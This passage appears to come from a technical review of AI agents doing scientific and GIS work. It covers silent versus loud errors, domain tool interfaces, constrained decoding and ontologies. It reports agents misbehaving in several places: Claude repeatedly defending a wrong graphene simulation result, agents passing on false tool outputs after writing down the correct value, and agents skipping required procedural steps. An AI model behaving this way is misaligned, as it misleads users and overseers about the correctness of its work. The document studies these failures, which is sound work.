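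Another task, depositing copper atoms on a surface, produced more visible failures. With GPT-5.4, 64% of the scripts passed. Human experts examined five closely and found two loud errors and no silent ones. The agents' most common mistake was defining the wrong region for inserting new atoms, which makes the simulation fail while it runs.

A language model graded most of these scripts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step was 1 fs. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on all 50 scripts from the separate tests and all 84 from the staged test. But the questions cover only mistakes that somebody anticipated, and four of the eight complete runs with errors contained errors that the staged test did not check for.

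### Fluid simulations that finish

*SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of six agents that sets up simulations in OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, from a written request, with or without a drawing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system passed 21 of 25 test cases (84%), with up to 20 rounds of correction for each.

The researchers sorted the errors along the way into five classes. Configuration errors (wrong settings for the solver, boundaries or material) were the most common, making up 71.1% of the errors in cases with drawings and 44.9% in cases with text alone. The other classes were faulty geometry, missing files, broken syntax and errors with no identifiable cause.

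These are all loud errors, because the counts come from OpenFOAM's messages about failed runs. The system counts any run that finishes without an error message as a success. Yang and colleagues compared a few of the results with the expected flow patterns and list better assessment of results as future work. The 84% is therefore the rate at which the agents got simulations to run, and the share of correct simulations could be lower.

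One example request in the SwarmFoam paper is for a RANS simulation, which uses a turbulence model. The request also specifies the solver icoFoam, which handles only smooth (laminar) flow and has no turbulence model. No simulation could satisfy both requirements. SwarmFoam completed a run anyway, and the paper presents the resulting flow pattern as a good match.

OpenFOAM reports some mistakes that would go unreported in other software. It attaches physical dimensions to its quantities and stops if an equation adds, say, a pressure to a velocity, but it cannot detect that a velocity is four times too high.

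### Wrong physics that looks right

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a case study, describes a mistake of exactly that size. In April and May 2026, a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used two coding agents to build a simulation of graphene growth. One agent ran on GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, the other on Claude Opus 4.6. To grow graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, engineers pass a gas containing a little methane through a hot tube, where the methane breaks down on a copper foil and leaves its carbon behind.

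When the researcher asked for the whole model in a single prompt, the simulation never converged, so the failure was obvious. Building the model in six stages produced working simulations, but some contained silent errors. Chiang and He describe two "false summits", their term for simulations that run and look plausible but have the wrong physics.

**Methane that disappears without a reaction.** Let ρ be the density of the gas, **u** its velocity and Y the share of its mass that is methane. The flow carries methane at a rate ρ**u**Y. The divergence ∇· measures the net flow out of a point. In steady flow, with no reaction and ignoring diffusion, methane obeys ∇·(ρ**u**Y) = 0. The gas as a whole obeys ∇·(ρ**u**) = 0, so a constant Y satisfies the methane equation. This makes sense because heating a gas mixture does not by itself change the share that is methane.

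Both models left out the density and used ∇·(**u**Y), which expands to

∇·(**u**Y) = **u**·∇Y + Y ∇·**u**

The last term is zero if the density is constant, but this gas expands about fourfold as it warms from 300 K to 1,273 K, so ∇·**u** reaches about 100 per second. The term then removes methane wherever the gas expands, although nothing is consuming it.

The simulation showed a small dip in methane around the copper foil, where a real reaction would use it up. Another version suppressed the flow term to remove the dip, but methane then fell to 27% of its inlet level across much of the heated zone, which also looked like the effect of a reaction. Switching the reaction off exposes the error, because the methane level should then be the same everywhere. In that test, the level varied by less than 0.01% with the correct equation.

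Carbon can only settle on bare copper, so growth should slow down as the foil fills up. The growth rate therefore needs a factor that shrinks with 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction of the foil already covered. Claude had discussed this effect but left the factor out. After a correction, it wrote the formula for gas density upside down, and the simulated foil was 98.5% covered within half a second, about 200 times too fast.

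The usual checks found nothing wrong. The simulation converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost exact. When the researcher questioned how quickly the foil filled up, Claude defended the result with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the flow supplies the reactants. Claude gave more elaborate versions of the same argument when prompted twice more. A low Damköhler number explains why the methane level barely changes, but it doesn't explain why the foil fills up so quickly and, if anything, suggests slow chemistry.

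A short calculation would have shown that the agent's answer was wrong. Dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer by the rate at which it arrives gives the expected time, which Chiang and He put at around 100 seconds. Other figures in their paper give nearly 900 seconds, which would make the error even larger. When asked to check its own work, the agent only gave better arguments for the wrong answer. The researcher eventually found the mistakes by checking the equations term by term.

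The wrong velocity is an example of what Chiang and He call "silent drift", an unverified value that carries over from one stage to the next. The GPT agent set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The check at that stage covered the flow pattern but not the absolute speed, so the value passed and remained in place for 13 more prompts. The agent probably used the furnace temperature instead of the inlet temperature, because computing the inlet speed from the flow rate, pressure and tube size gives 14.6 m/s for gas at 1,273 K and 3.45 m/s for gas at 300 K.

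This is one researcher's experience with one problem, and the same person built the model and classified the errors. It shows that such failures happen, but not how often. An agent wrongly defended a result in three of the four combinations of model and working method, so the problem was not confined to one model.

### Comparing the domains

| Software | Typical loud errors | Typical silent errors | Main doubt about the grading |
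|---|---|---|---|
| GIS | Failed tool calls, no output file | Missing or misordered steps, wrong units | May reject acceptable answers |
| Clinical records | Requests the server rejects | Orders described but never placed, omitted warnings | A language model grades part of the work |
| Atomic simulation (Paimon) | Wrong region for new atoms | Wrong analysis option, wrong starting point | Covers only anticipated mistakes |
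| Fluid simulation (SwarmFoam) | Wrong settings, faulty geometry | Not measured | A finished run counts as correct |

Loud errors are easier to fix because the agent receives an error message and can try again. Removing SwarmFoam's error correction cut its pass rate by 60%. Silent errors produce no message, so they tend to remain in the finished work. As agents get better at recovering from error messages, a larger share of their remaining failures will probably be silent.

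The scores are not comparable across domains because the tests define success differently. Yang and colleagues accept any run that finishes, while Pothuri and colleagues reject a result that is off by more than 0.01%. SwarmFoam's 84% and Gemini's 32.7% in GIS therefore do not show that fluid simulation is easier than making maps. SwarmFoam's score would probably fall if its test required correct values. A looser tolerance would raise the GIS scores, particularly in terrain analysis, where many results narrowly missed the limit.

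### Failing a task and breaking a rule

These scores measure whether an agent finished its task correctly, so a wrong or missing result counts as a failure. They don't measure whether the agent broke a rule along the way. An agent can reach a correct result and still break a rule by doing something forbidden, such as overwriting the city's original data, or by skipping a required step, such as an allergy check before a prescription.

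An agent that draws a correct map but overwrites the original schools layer has completed the task but broken a rule. An agent can also fail without breaking any rule about how it may use the software, as when its map includes closed schools (Fault B) or when it refuses every request.

In some of Paimon's test runs, an agent broke a rule but still produced a valid result. The written procedure replaces ordinary hydrogen with a heavier form during an early stage to save computing time. The single agent skipped this step in four runs. That stage took twice as long, but the physics stayed valid.

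PhysicianBench partly mixes safety with other measures of performance. Its documentation checkpoints include the absence of unsafe recommendations, and a failure there counts the same as a missing detail in a note. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.5's score of 46% how many of the other 54% of its runs would have harmed a patient.

The distinction affects which protections are possible. A checker can't recognise a wrong diagnosis without some independent information about the right one, but a program can enforce the allergy rule just by checking, before the agent prescribes a drug, that it has looked up the patient's allergies.

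## From mouse clicks and scripts to fixed domain tools

An agent can only make the errors that its interface allows. The interface, which a developer chooses before the first run, is the set of actions the agent can take in the software. An agent that controls the mouse can press any button a person could, while an agent with a single buffer function can only draw buffers.

In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) sort 31 agent systems for particle physics by their interface. The table follows their order, starting with the interface that leaves the most to the model. Their survey has no class for screen control, which belongs at the top because the model has to work out even where to click.

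| Interface | What the model produces | What stays fixed | Systems in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control | Clicks, scrolls and keystrokes | The program behind the windows | – |
| Free code | Scripts and shell commands | Only the libraries that the scripts use | 12 |
| Structured hand-offs | Scripts, plus intermediate files in a set format | The format of those files | 7 |
| Configuration of a fixed program | Settings, commands or an input file | The program that does the science | 4 |
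| Domain tools | Calls to named functions | The functions and their lists of arguments | 8 |

With the last two interfaces, specialists test the scientific operation before any agent uses it. In each run, they still have to check that the agent picked the right operation, configured it correctly and combined it sensibly with others. With free code and structured hand-offs, they also have to check a newly written program.

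### Screen control

An agent with screen control receives a screenshot and responds with a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. This works with almost any program that a person can use, including old software that an agent can't control any other way.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran such agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as spreadsheets, browsers and image editors. Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

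The researchers looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Switching off random sampling helped two of three smaller models and hurt the third, whose pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions helped more, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. But the researchers took the clarifications from the grading scripts, and an ordinary user may not think to give such details. Vague requests would cause trouble with any interface.

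Average scores have risen since. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, averaged 90.8% over five repetitions of 50 selected OSWorld tasks. That score includes partial credit, and the paper does not report pass^k. If 90.8% were a plain success rate, pass^10 could be anywhere between about 38% and 91%, depending on how the failures are distributed across the tasks. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, Astra's best score was 76.9%.

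Some failures come from the software between the model and the screen. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 such failures in 40 open-source applications and sorted them into 11 patterns. All 11 leave the agent with a false view of what is on the screen or what its last action did. In 119 of the failures, the software kept running but behaved wrongly.

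One agent application typed a WhatsApp greeting correctly but failed to send it, because its own small, transparent status window covered the send button and received the click. Another application replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with one of 500. A third always reported a screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels to the model, whatever the real size.

The 335 failures show which kinds of failure can occur but not how often a user would encounter them, because Shao and colleagues started from 99 defects in bug reports and searched the other applications for the same mistakes. They also wrote a program that searches an application's code for missing checks. On 20 further applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms.

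The harness can turn a correct action into a wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test application that records every click and keystroke it receives, to compare them with the model's commands. When a Gemini model output a command to scroll down by five clicks of the wheel, its harness scrolled up by 600. A harness for Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before clicking, which turned a Ctrl-click into an ordinary click.

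They also tested the underlying layer that delivers input to the virtual computer, and 83 of its 94 supported actions worked. One of the failures typed ">" instead of "<". In a GIS, this would turn the filter "built < 1990" into "built > 1990" and select the wrong buildings without an error message. After the researchers corrected the code, all 94 actions worked in each of five repetitions, but correcting the model's own choices is much harder.

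### Free code and its four classes of error

An agent that writes scripts doesn't have to find buttons, and a script can do things that no menu offers.

Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, argue against this approach for scientific work. They work at Kitware, the company that develops ParaView, a program for analysing and displaying simulation results. They use four classes of error from a study by Zhao and colleagues of scripts that language models wrote for scientific visualisation. The planner's request for land near schools can illustrate all four:

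- A missing module means that the script lacks a component or processing step it needs. The script might add up the circles' areas without first merging those that overlap.
- A missing parameter means that the step is there but lacks a necessary setting.
- An invented function does not exist in the library, although its name sounds right, such as "buffer_on_globe".
- A wrong strategy answers a different question. The planner may want the land within 500 m on foot, and the script draws circles that ignore a river without a bridge.

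Some of these classes of error are easier to notice than others. An invented function is normally easy to notice because it stops the script. A missing parameter often raises no error because the library fills in a default. Fault A, the buffer in stretched map units, can happen this way if the agent never chooses how to measure distance and the default uses the flat map. A wrong strategy usually raises no error either.

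In an example Lee and colleagues give with real data, a user asks for the dominant features of the air pressure over a wing. A script could list the critical points (peaks, lows and the saddles between them) directly. It would run without errors, but on their data it gives 342 points, many of which are noise from the simulation's grid. An expert would smooth away the smallest fluctuations first, which leaves 213.

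Scripts also depend on names that vary between programs. The flow simulator FUN3D stores the friction of air on a surface in an array named "Cf", while OpenFOAM uses "wallShearStress". According to Lee and colleagues, a script written for one can run on the other's data and produce empty or wrong results without an error message.

### Fixing the files, then the program

Structured hand-offs leave the scripts unconstrained but fix the format of what passes between stages. In one of the particle physics systems, a first stage reads a publication and extracts its rules for selecting collisions into a structured list, and a later stage writes the code from that list. The fixed format makes missing entries easy to detect, but it does not show whether the entries are correct or whether the code follows them.

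In the next class, the agent prepares the input for an established program instead of writing scientific code. This input might be a settings file or a short text in a language made for the purpose. A small language can exclude meaningless instructions, so the agent cannot write them. But the agent can still choose a wrong setting for a well-tested program, as the "com" option in the LAMMPS scripts showed.

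### One domain tool call, step by step

A domain tool narrows the choice further, to one operation and a few arguments. Suppose a developer writes this tool for the city's planners:

```
name:         buffer
description:  Returns the land within a true ground distance
              of every feature in a layer.
arguments:
  layer:               "schools", "parcels" or "rivers"
  distance_in_metres:  a number
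```

A tool's schema lists its arguments and their permitted forms. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a standard machine-readable format.

**Discovery.** The harness must first find out which tools exist. Many harnesses do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server lists the tools and runs them, and a client inside the harness requests the list and sends the calls. The harness translates between MCP and the different tool-call formats used by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The city's developer can therefore write the buffer tool once for use in any harness that supports MCP. Major coding harnesses support it, but only five of the 31 systems in the survey by Menzo and colleagues offer their scientific operations this way.

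The harness passes the description and schema of the "buffer" tool to the model. The model reads the planner's request, chooses the tool and starts writing a call to it.

**Constrained decoding.** A model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time and gives each possible next token t a probability p(t). With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model first works out the set A of tokens that the schema allows at this point. It then gives every other token a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

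p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A

The model cannot produce a misspelt argument or put a word where a number belongs. This works only if the company or program running the model supports it.

The server validates the call again because not every harness uses constrained decoding, and someone may have deleted the layer in the meantime. If the call is invalid, the server returns an error message so the agent can correct the call.

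When it runs, the function reads the layer's coordinate system and measures 500 m along the Earth's curved surface, whether the layer uses Web Mercator, plain latitudes and longitudes, or another supported system. If it does not recognise the system, it should stop with an error.

The server returns structured data, such as the name of the new layer, the number of circles (50) and their total area (39.3 km²), instead of a picture. The agent can use these values in its next step.

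This tool removes Fault A as long as the function is correct, the layer's file records the correct coordinate system, and the agent has no other way to draw a buffer.

The result still contains Fault B because the tool also drew circles around the 10 closed schools. A planner who knows how many schools are open might notice the error from the count of 50.

### Correct form and correct meaning

Menzo and colleagues divide domain tools by when the software enforces the schema. With a valid-by-construction tool, constrained decoding prevents malformed calls. With a valid-by-rejection tool, the model can write anything, and the harness or server returns malformed calls with an explanation. Rejection works with every model provider but adds a step each time a call is rejected. Only two of the systems they survey are valid by construction, and both are versions of HEPTAPOD, which some of them built.

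Constraining a model's output to be valid can hide a useful error. Suppose that, without this constraint, the model would request a layer named "open_schools", which does not exist. We treat each layer name as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Layer name | Model's probability | After constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| open_schools | 0.60 | 0 |
| schools | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| parcels | 0.10 | 0.25 |

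With rejection, the agent would probably request "open_schools" and get an error because no such layer exists. It might then look for a column that gives each school's status. With constrained decoding, it would most likely select "schools" and draw circles around the closed ones too, without any error message. The model receives the list of layers beforehand, so it should rarely try to request a missing one. A developer could also add a permitted value such as "none of these" for cases where nothing fits.

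Neither method checks whether a value means what the user intended. If the planner asks for 500 feet and the agent passes 500 to "distance_in_metres", the call satisfies the schema but the buffer is more than three times as wide as requested. The argument's name makes this mistake less likely but does not prevent it. A program can also check values, for example by rejecting a negative mass in a physics calculation, but such a check would miss this error because 500 metres is a reasonable distance.

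### Kitware's ParaView system

Lee and colleagues built a full set of domain tools for ParaView. A language model plans the analysis, fixed tools carry it out, and the model then explains the results. The model also has access to an ontology, a small file of expert knowledge, which in their experiment improved its explanations but not its choice of tools. The tools return numbers that the model can use to decide its next step. For example, one tool measures the thin layer of slowed air along a wing and returns the layer's thickness and the air speed at each height.

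They argue that this design removes two of the four classes of error in scripts and makes the others less common.

| Error class | Claim by Lee and colleagues | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented functions | Cannot occur, because the model picks from a fixed list | Invented values for the arguments |
| Missing modules | Cannot occur, because each tool contains its own working code | A necessary tool call left out |
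| Missing parameters | Tools supply defaults and look up field names | A default that does not suit the data |
| Wrong strategy | Less common, because the ontology guides the plan | Working tools applied to the wrong question |

Lee and colleagues argue for the claim from the design. They did not give the same tasks to a script-writing agent and compare the number of errors. For invented functions, the argument is enough, because the server cannot run a function it doesn't have. A tested buffer function gives a similar guarantee against Fault A. But invented functions are also the errors that a script-writing agent can most easily correct by itself, because it gets an error message.

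The claim about missing modules is too broad. A tool's code fixes the steps within it, but an agent can still fail to call the tool. The GIS agents described earlier often left out a necessary operation even though they had only ready-made functions. A developer can reduce these omissions by putting a whole sequence, such as smoothing a field and then finding its critical points, into one tool.

One of Kitware's own test runs shows that a model limited to fixed tools can still invent the arguments it passes to them. A user asked for the critical points of the pressure field and for streamlines starting from them. The planner, a fairly small model running locally, chose the right tools from a list of 38 and put them in the right order. But it asked for a field named "Pressure" when the array in the file was named "p", and the first call returned nothing until the name was corrected.

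Lee and colleagues say this shows why a tool should look up names itself. They are right that it should, but their tools were already supposed to translate such names, and this call still got through. An empty result is also risky, because an agent could report that the field has no critical points. A schema that listed the arrays in the open file would have ruled out "Pressure".

The closest thing to a direct test comes from a different kind of work, turning flowcharts of business processes into working agents. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) compared two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, with a system that follows a fixed template, using ten flowcharts. The comparison covered 100 working agents from each system and 30,543 test cases in total. The agents built from the template scored about 9 to 20 percentage points higher for exact use of tools and made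 about a third as many errors in tool calls.

The template did not reduce the number of attempts compared with Cline, as both needed 117 to produce 100 working agents. The researchers also designed the flowcharts themselves and included only processes in which the inputs fully determine the right path, which suits a template well. A planner's request or a patient's history usually does not determine the path so completely.

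### Scientific contracts

Two domain tools can each be correct and still give a wrong result when used together. One simulation tool might save atoms' positions wrapped back into the simulation box, while the next requires unwrapped positions. Both schemas would describe the positions as lists of numbers, so the call would pass validation.

Menzo and colleagues propose that every tool should come with a machine-readable scientific contract. The contract uses a shared vocabulary to state what the tool requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. In particle physics, a schema might specify that an argument is a number, while the contract adds that it is a mass in a certain unit and frame of reference.

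A program called a compatibility resolver would compare these statements. It would first check that the chosen tools can work together. Whenever one tool's output became another's input, it would compare what the first tool guarantees with what the second requires. Some properties depend on the arguments of a call, such as a choice of units, so the resolver would attach these properties to the output file and check them again later.

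Take a tool that computes slopes from an elevation grid. It needs horizontal distances in the same unit as the heights, but many grids give positions in degrees. Suppose its contract requires metres for both. The resolver could then reach one of four verdicts:

| Properties of the grid | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and heights in metres | Compatible | The tool runs |
| Positions in degrees, heights in metres | Convertible | A registered converter changes the positions first |
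| Heights replaced by land-use codes | Incompatible | The tool does not run |
| No unit given for the heights | Unresolved | The agent and the user see the open question |

The last verdict could even help with Fault B. If the planners' tool required a layer of open schools only, and the city's layer came with no information about which schools it contained, the resolver would report an open question before anyone drew a circle. The city would still have to keep that information up to date, because a layer wrongly labelled as containing only open schools would pass.

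So far this is only a proposal. Menzo and colleagues write that agents in particle physics have no shared system of this kind, and that earlier attempts to record such information in the field were hard to maintain. A contract can also cover only the properties that someone has thought to include.

### What domain tools cost

The most obvious cost is flexibility. If a planner wants walking distances and the agent has only the buffer tool, it should say that it cannot do the job. It may draw circles instead, which is a silent error that the narrow choice of tools has encouraged. Menzo and colleagues recommend free code while a method is still changing, and a fixed tool once specialists agree on how to do it. An agent can also have both, but then the tools no longer remove any errors, because the agent can go around them. (Taking away its general access to the computer is a separate protection.)

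Developers also have to write and maintain the tools. To add a second field of analysis to the ParaView system, Lee and colleagues needed about 400 lines of code for four tools and a 60-line ontology. That is little code, but the four tools only wrap functions that ParaView users already had. When ParaView 6.1 moved one feature to a different function, the developers had to adapt a tool. Long lists of tools also cause trouble, because every description takes up space in the model's context and similar tools are easy to confuse. Menzo and colleagues suggest giving the agent a small selection of tools for each kind of task and recording the exact version of every tool.

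The third drawback is that users have to trust the tool. An error in the buffer function would affect every planner's map in the same way, so comparing repeated runs would not reveal it. Good tools can also give bad results when the data do not suit them. When FUN3D splits a simulation across several processors, it saves some grid cells twice along the borders between the parts. Lee and colleagues found that these duplicate cells produced false critical points, and had to remove the duplicates before the analysis. In another test, their tool returned a plausible number for the shape of the air layer along a wing. Only a further check showed that the grid had too few cells there for the number to mean much.

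An attentive agent might notice a result like this and question it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often agents do this. They gave 14 models web search, an assistant model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code to do arithmetic. They then secretly changed the tools' answers. In the arithmetic test, for example, they multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed its sign half the time.

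| Tool | False results that agents passed on | The same, where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising assistant | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column matters most because it covers only problems the model had already answered correctly without the tool, whereas relying on a tool is reasonable when the model does not know the answer. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems on its own, yet it adopted the tool's false result in 49.1% of the cases it could solve. Muse Glimmer did so in only 4.7%. When the false result had the right sign, the models as a group accepted it about half the time, even on problems they could solve.

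In some records, Yang and colleagues found that the model expressed doubt about the tool's result and even wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. When tasks combined two tools and both returned false results, the share of correct answers fell from over 98% to about 20–26%.

These rates come from general questions and short calculations, so they may not carry over to professional software, where the problem could well be worse. A model can do much of that arithmetic without a tool, but it can't recall how much land lies within 500 m of a particular city's schools. If a faulty buffer tool returned a quarter of the right area, the agent would have little to check the result against.

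Instructions to verify tool results reduced the acceptance of false results for all three tools, and they reduced accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. Labels that marked a search result as unreliable also helped somewhat. For a domain tool, the developer can do more by testing the function on cases with known answers before any agent uses it. A single school at latitude 60° would be enough to test the buffer tool, which should return a circle with an area of 0.785 km².

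## Giving the agent knowledge of the domain

A tested domain tool carries out its operation correctly, but the agent still has to decide when that operation suits the question and what the result means. Both decisions require expertise that the model may lack or misapply. A developer can supply this expertise as text that the harness adds to the model's input.

### Instructions, skills and retrieved documents

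The simplest method is to add a line to the agent's standing instructions. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this was enough. The agent, which writes Python code for GIS work, was running on a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. It completed an analysis of elk movements, but its output files were empty because it used a command that displays a plot instead of saving it. After the researchers added a line telling it always to save plots, it produced a proper map in 12 rounds instead of running out of rounds at 20.

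Standing instructions take up space in every request, even when they don't apply. A skill is a written procedure for one kind of work, which the developer can attach to an agent. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes skills as packages of workflows, conventions and guidance on using particular software. A skill for the city's planners might tell the agent to check which schools are open, draw the buffers, merge the overlaps and report how many schools it used. A model can skip a line of a written procedure as easily as any other text, so *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) goes too far in saying that skills "restrict" the agent's reasoning to tested steps.

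*SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without expert-checked skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills raised performance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the combination. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports more detailed results from an earlier edition of the benchmark, where skills raised the success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, so agents still failed more often than they succeeded. In that edition, skills of moderate length added 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered performance by 2.9 points.

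With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the harness searches a library of documents and gives the model the passages that best match the request. This suits manuals that are too long to include in full, but the search can only return what somebody has put in the library.

Han and colleagues give two examples of knowledge their agents lacked. In a flood analysis, the reference solution counts land as flooded if its elevation is −200 cm or lower. All six models they tested used zero instead and greatly overestimated the flooded area. In a study of fire stations, the reference solution draws a 2,500 m buffer around each station, based on response-time standards. The models used distances between 500 and 1,000 m, which made the area without coverage three to five times too large.

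Han and colleagues argue that retrieval cannot fix such errors because it supplies documentation about software, not professional judgement. But what it supplies depends on the documents it searches, and a system that searched the fire service's own standards could well return the figure of 2,500 m. The agent would still have to realise that it needed to look up the distance, and no error message would prompt it to do so, because the software accepts a buffer of 1,000 m.

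### An ontology entry for flow separation

An ontology is a structured description of the things in a field and how they are related. Lee and colleagues wrote one for their ParaView system. Each entry links a phenomenon to the quantities that reveal it and the tools that compute them. Experts wrote about 30 entries on the flow of air around wings and other bodies.

One covers flow separation, where the air breaks away from the surface of a wing. Beneath the separated flow, the air next to the surface moves backwards, so its friction on the wing changes direction.

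| Field | Content for flow separation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | `flow_separation` | Identifies the entry |
| Indicators | `Cf_zero_crossing`, `reversed_BL_velocity` | Friction changes sign; air near the surface flows backwards |
| Tools | `show_forces`, `show_boundary_layer` | The first extracts the friction, the second the air speed at each height |
| Follow-ups | `boundary_layer_profiles`, `upstream_transition_check` | Further checks if the first result suggests separation |
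| Significance | More pressure drag, less lift, possible onset of stall | Helps the model explain why the result matters |

A user who asks whether the flow separates does not need to know any of these terms, because the model can look up the entry, call the two tools and recommend the further checks.

An ontology can also hold the history of one installation. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes such an ontology for an industrial energy plant. It contains the plant's measured values, quantities derived from them by physical relations, and lessons from the operators' journal, each linked to the measurements it concerns. An agent that looks up a sensor can therefore also find past problems with it.

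Someone has to keep this knowledge up to date. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that maintenance costs more where regulations change quickly, and that a missing concept leaves a gap in the agent's knowledge. Lee and colleagues likewise report that when a question falls outside their ontology, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Kitware's experiment

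Lee and colleagues tested what their ontologies contribute, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They first compared the tools the model chose with a list of tools that experts would use, measuring precision (the share of its chosen tools that were on the list) and recall (the share of the listed tools that it chose). Giving the model the ontology did not change either measure. Lee and colleagues think the model could already choose well from the tool descriptions.

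This result weakens the paper's claim that the ontology makes wrong strategies less common. The paper says that a model without the ontology often plans poorly, for example by leaving out a necessary preparatory step, but the experiment found no such difference. The ontology may improve the order of the steps, which precision and recall do not normally measure.

The second test had 34 multiple-choice questions about what a result means. Some concerned the shape factor H, which summarises how the air speeds up with height above a wing. If u is the speed at height y and U is the speed just outside the slowed layer, then

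H = ∫ (1 − u/U) dy / ∫ (u/U)(1 − u/U) dy

The boundary layer's shape factor, H, is about 1.4 in a turbulent layer and 2.6 in a smooth, laminar one. Values above 3 indicate separation. Without help, the model also classified laminar and separated flows as turbulent, so an engineer who relied on its answer might overlook a stall.

The researchers supplied the same knowledge in different ways. The last column follows from the accuracies they report.

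| What the model received | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| No ontology | 0.41 | 14 |
| The whole ontology | 0.56 | 19 |
| A tool response in which it had to find the relevant fact | 0.74 | 25 |
| Only the relevant fact, placed directly in its context | 0.91 | 31 |

The single fact corrected 18 answers and made one correct answer wrong. If it had no effect, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The advantage of the single fact over the whole ontology is also too large to be plausibly due to chance. The smaller differences in the table are much less certain because each amounts to only five or six questions.

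The direction of the effect is clear for this model and these questions, but its size is not, although Lee and colleagues call both unambiguous. With 31 correct answers out of 34, the true accuracy could be between about 76% and 98%. Even that range assumes the questions are independent, but several depended on the same fact about H, so one correction could fix many answers at once.

The test was also easier than real work in that the model received exactly the fact it needed. In the full system, each tool's result names the relevant ontology entry, and the harness can fetch only that entry. This should work well for results the developers anticipated, but it won't help if the tool names the wrong entry or the entry itself is wrong.

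A stronger model might already know what H means and gain much less. The ontology made no difference on the topology questions that GPT-4o-mini could already answer. This fits a finding by Luong Tuan and Sanyal, cited in *Narrow and Deep*, that the benefit of an ontology depends on how well the model's training covered the field, not on the model's size. An ontology may therefore help most in specialised fields with little published text, whichever model is used.

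Correct facts also may not help when a measurement is bad. On the overly coarse wing grid, H came out at about 2, halfway between the ontology's turbulent and laminar values, so comparing it with them did not show which kind of flow it was.

### Inspecting the data first

Some of what an agent needs to know is only in the user's files. For example, a model asked about poverty is unlikely to guess that the poverty rates are in a column named "ACSHHBPOV". Han and colleagues therefore instruct the GISclaw agent to begin every task by listing the available files, then to print the column names, data types, coordinate systems and a few sample rows before writing any analysis code.

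Their earlier failures showed why this was needed. Across 50 tasks, eight failures happened only because the agent guessed a file's name wrong. It changed the capitalisation, or looked for "CensusBlock.geojson" when the file was called "block.geojson".

Han and colleagues tested the inspection rule with an ablation, removing it and comparing the results. They report that the rule eliminated guessed column names and significantly improved the 14B model's output, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible, since an agent that has just printed the names does not need to guess them. But printing a value does not guarantee that the model will use it. In a study of rural roads in Japan, the same model printed the land-use categories, including "RURAL", and then wrote code that incorrectly searched for "Rural".

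They do give figures for another kind of supplied knowledge, an expert's list of the steps for each task. The agent completed 47 of 50 tasks with the list and 48 without it. Its composite score rose by 0.114 with the list, but 30% of that score measures how closely the agent's operations and logs resemble the reference solution. Following the expert's steps will bring the agent closer to that solution, so part of the gain may not reflect better maps.

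In the main experiment, six models attempted the 50 tasks three times with each of two designs, for a total of 1,800 runs. One design used a single agent, and the other used a planner to divide the work into steps and a worker to carry them out. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B completed 52% of the tasks as a single agent and 79% with a planner. In an earlier version of the paper, with only 600 runs, it completed 61% with a planner, which is another reason to distrust results from one attempt per task. Some stronger models did much worse with a planner in that version. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 96%, the highest rate of all, to 32%.

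Completed tasks were often done incorrectly. In the 1,800 runs, the single-agent outputs that counted as successes had an average accuracy of only 0.549 for the Qwen model and 0.601 for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models had the expert's steps, but they used the wrong flood level and the wrong distance around fire stations. Either the steps left out the correct values or the models did not use them.

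### Guidelines without suitable tools

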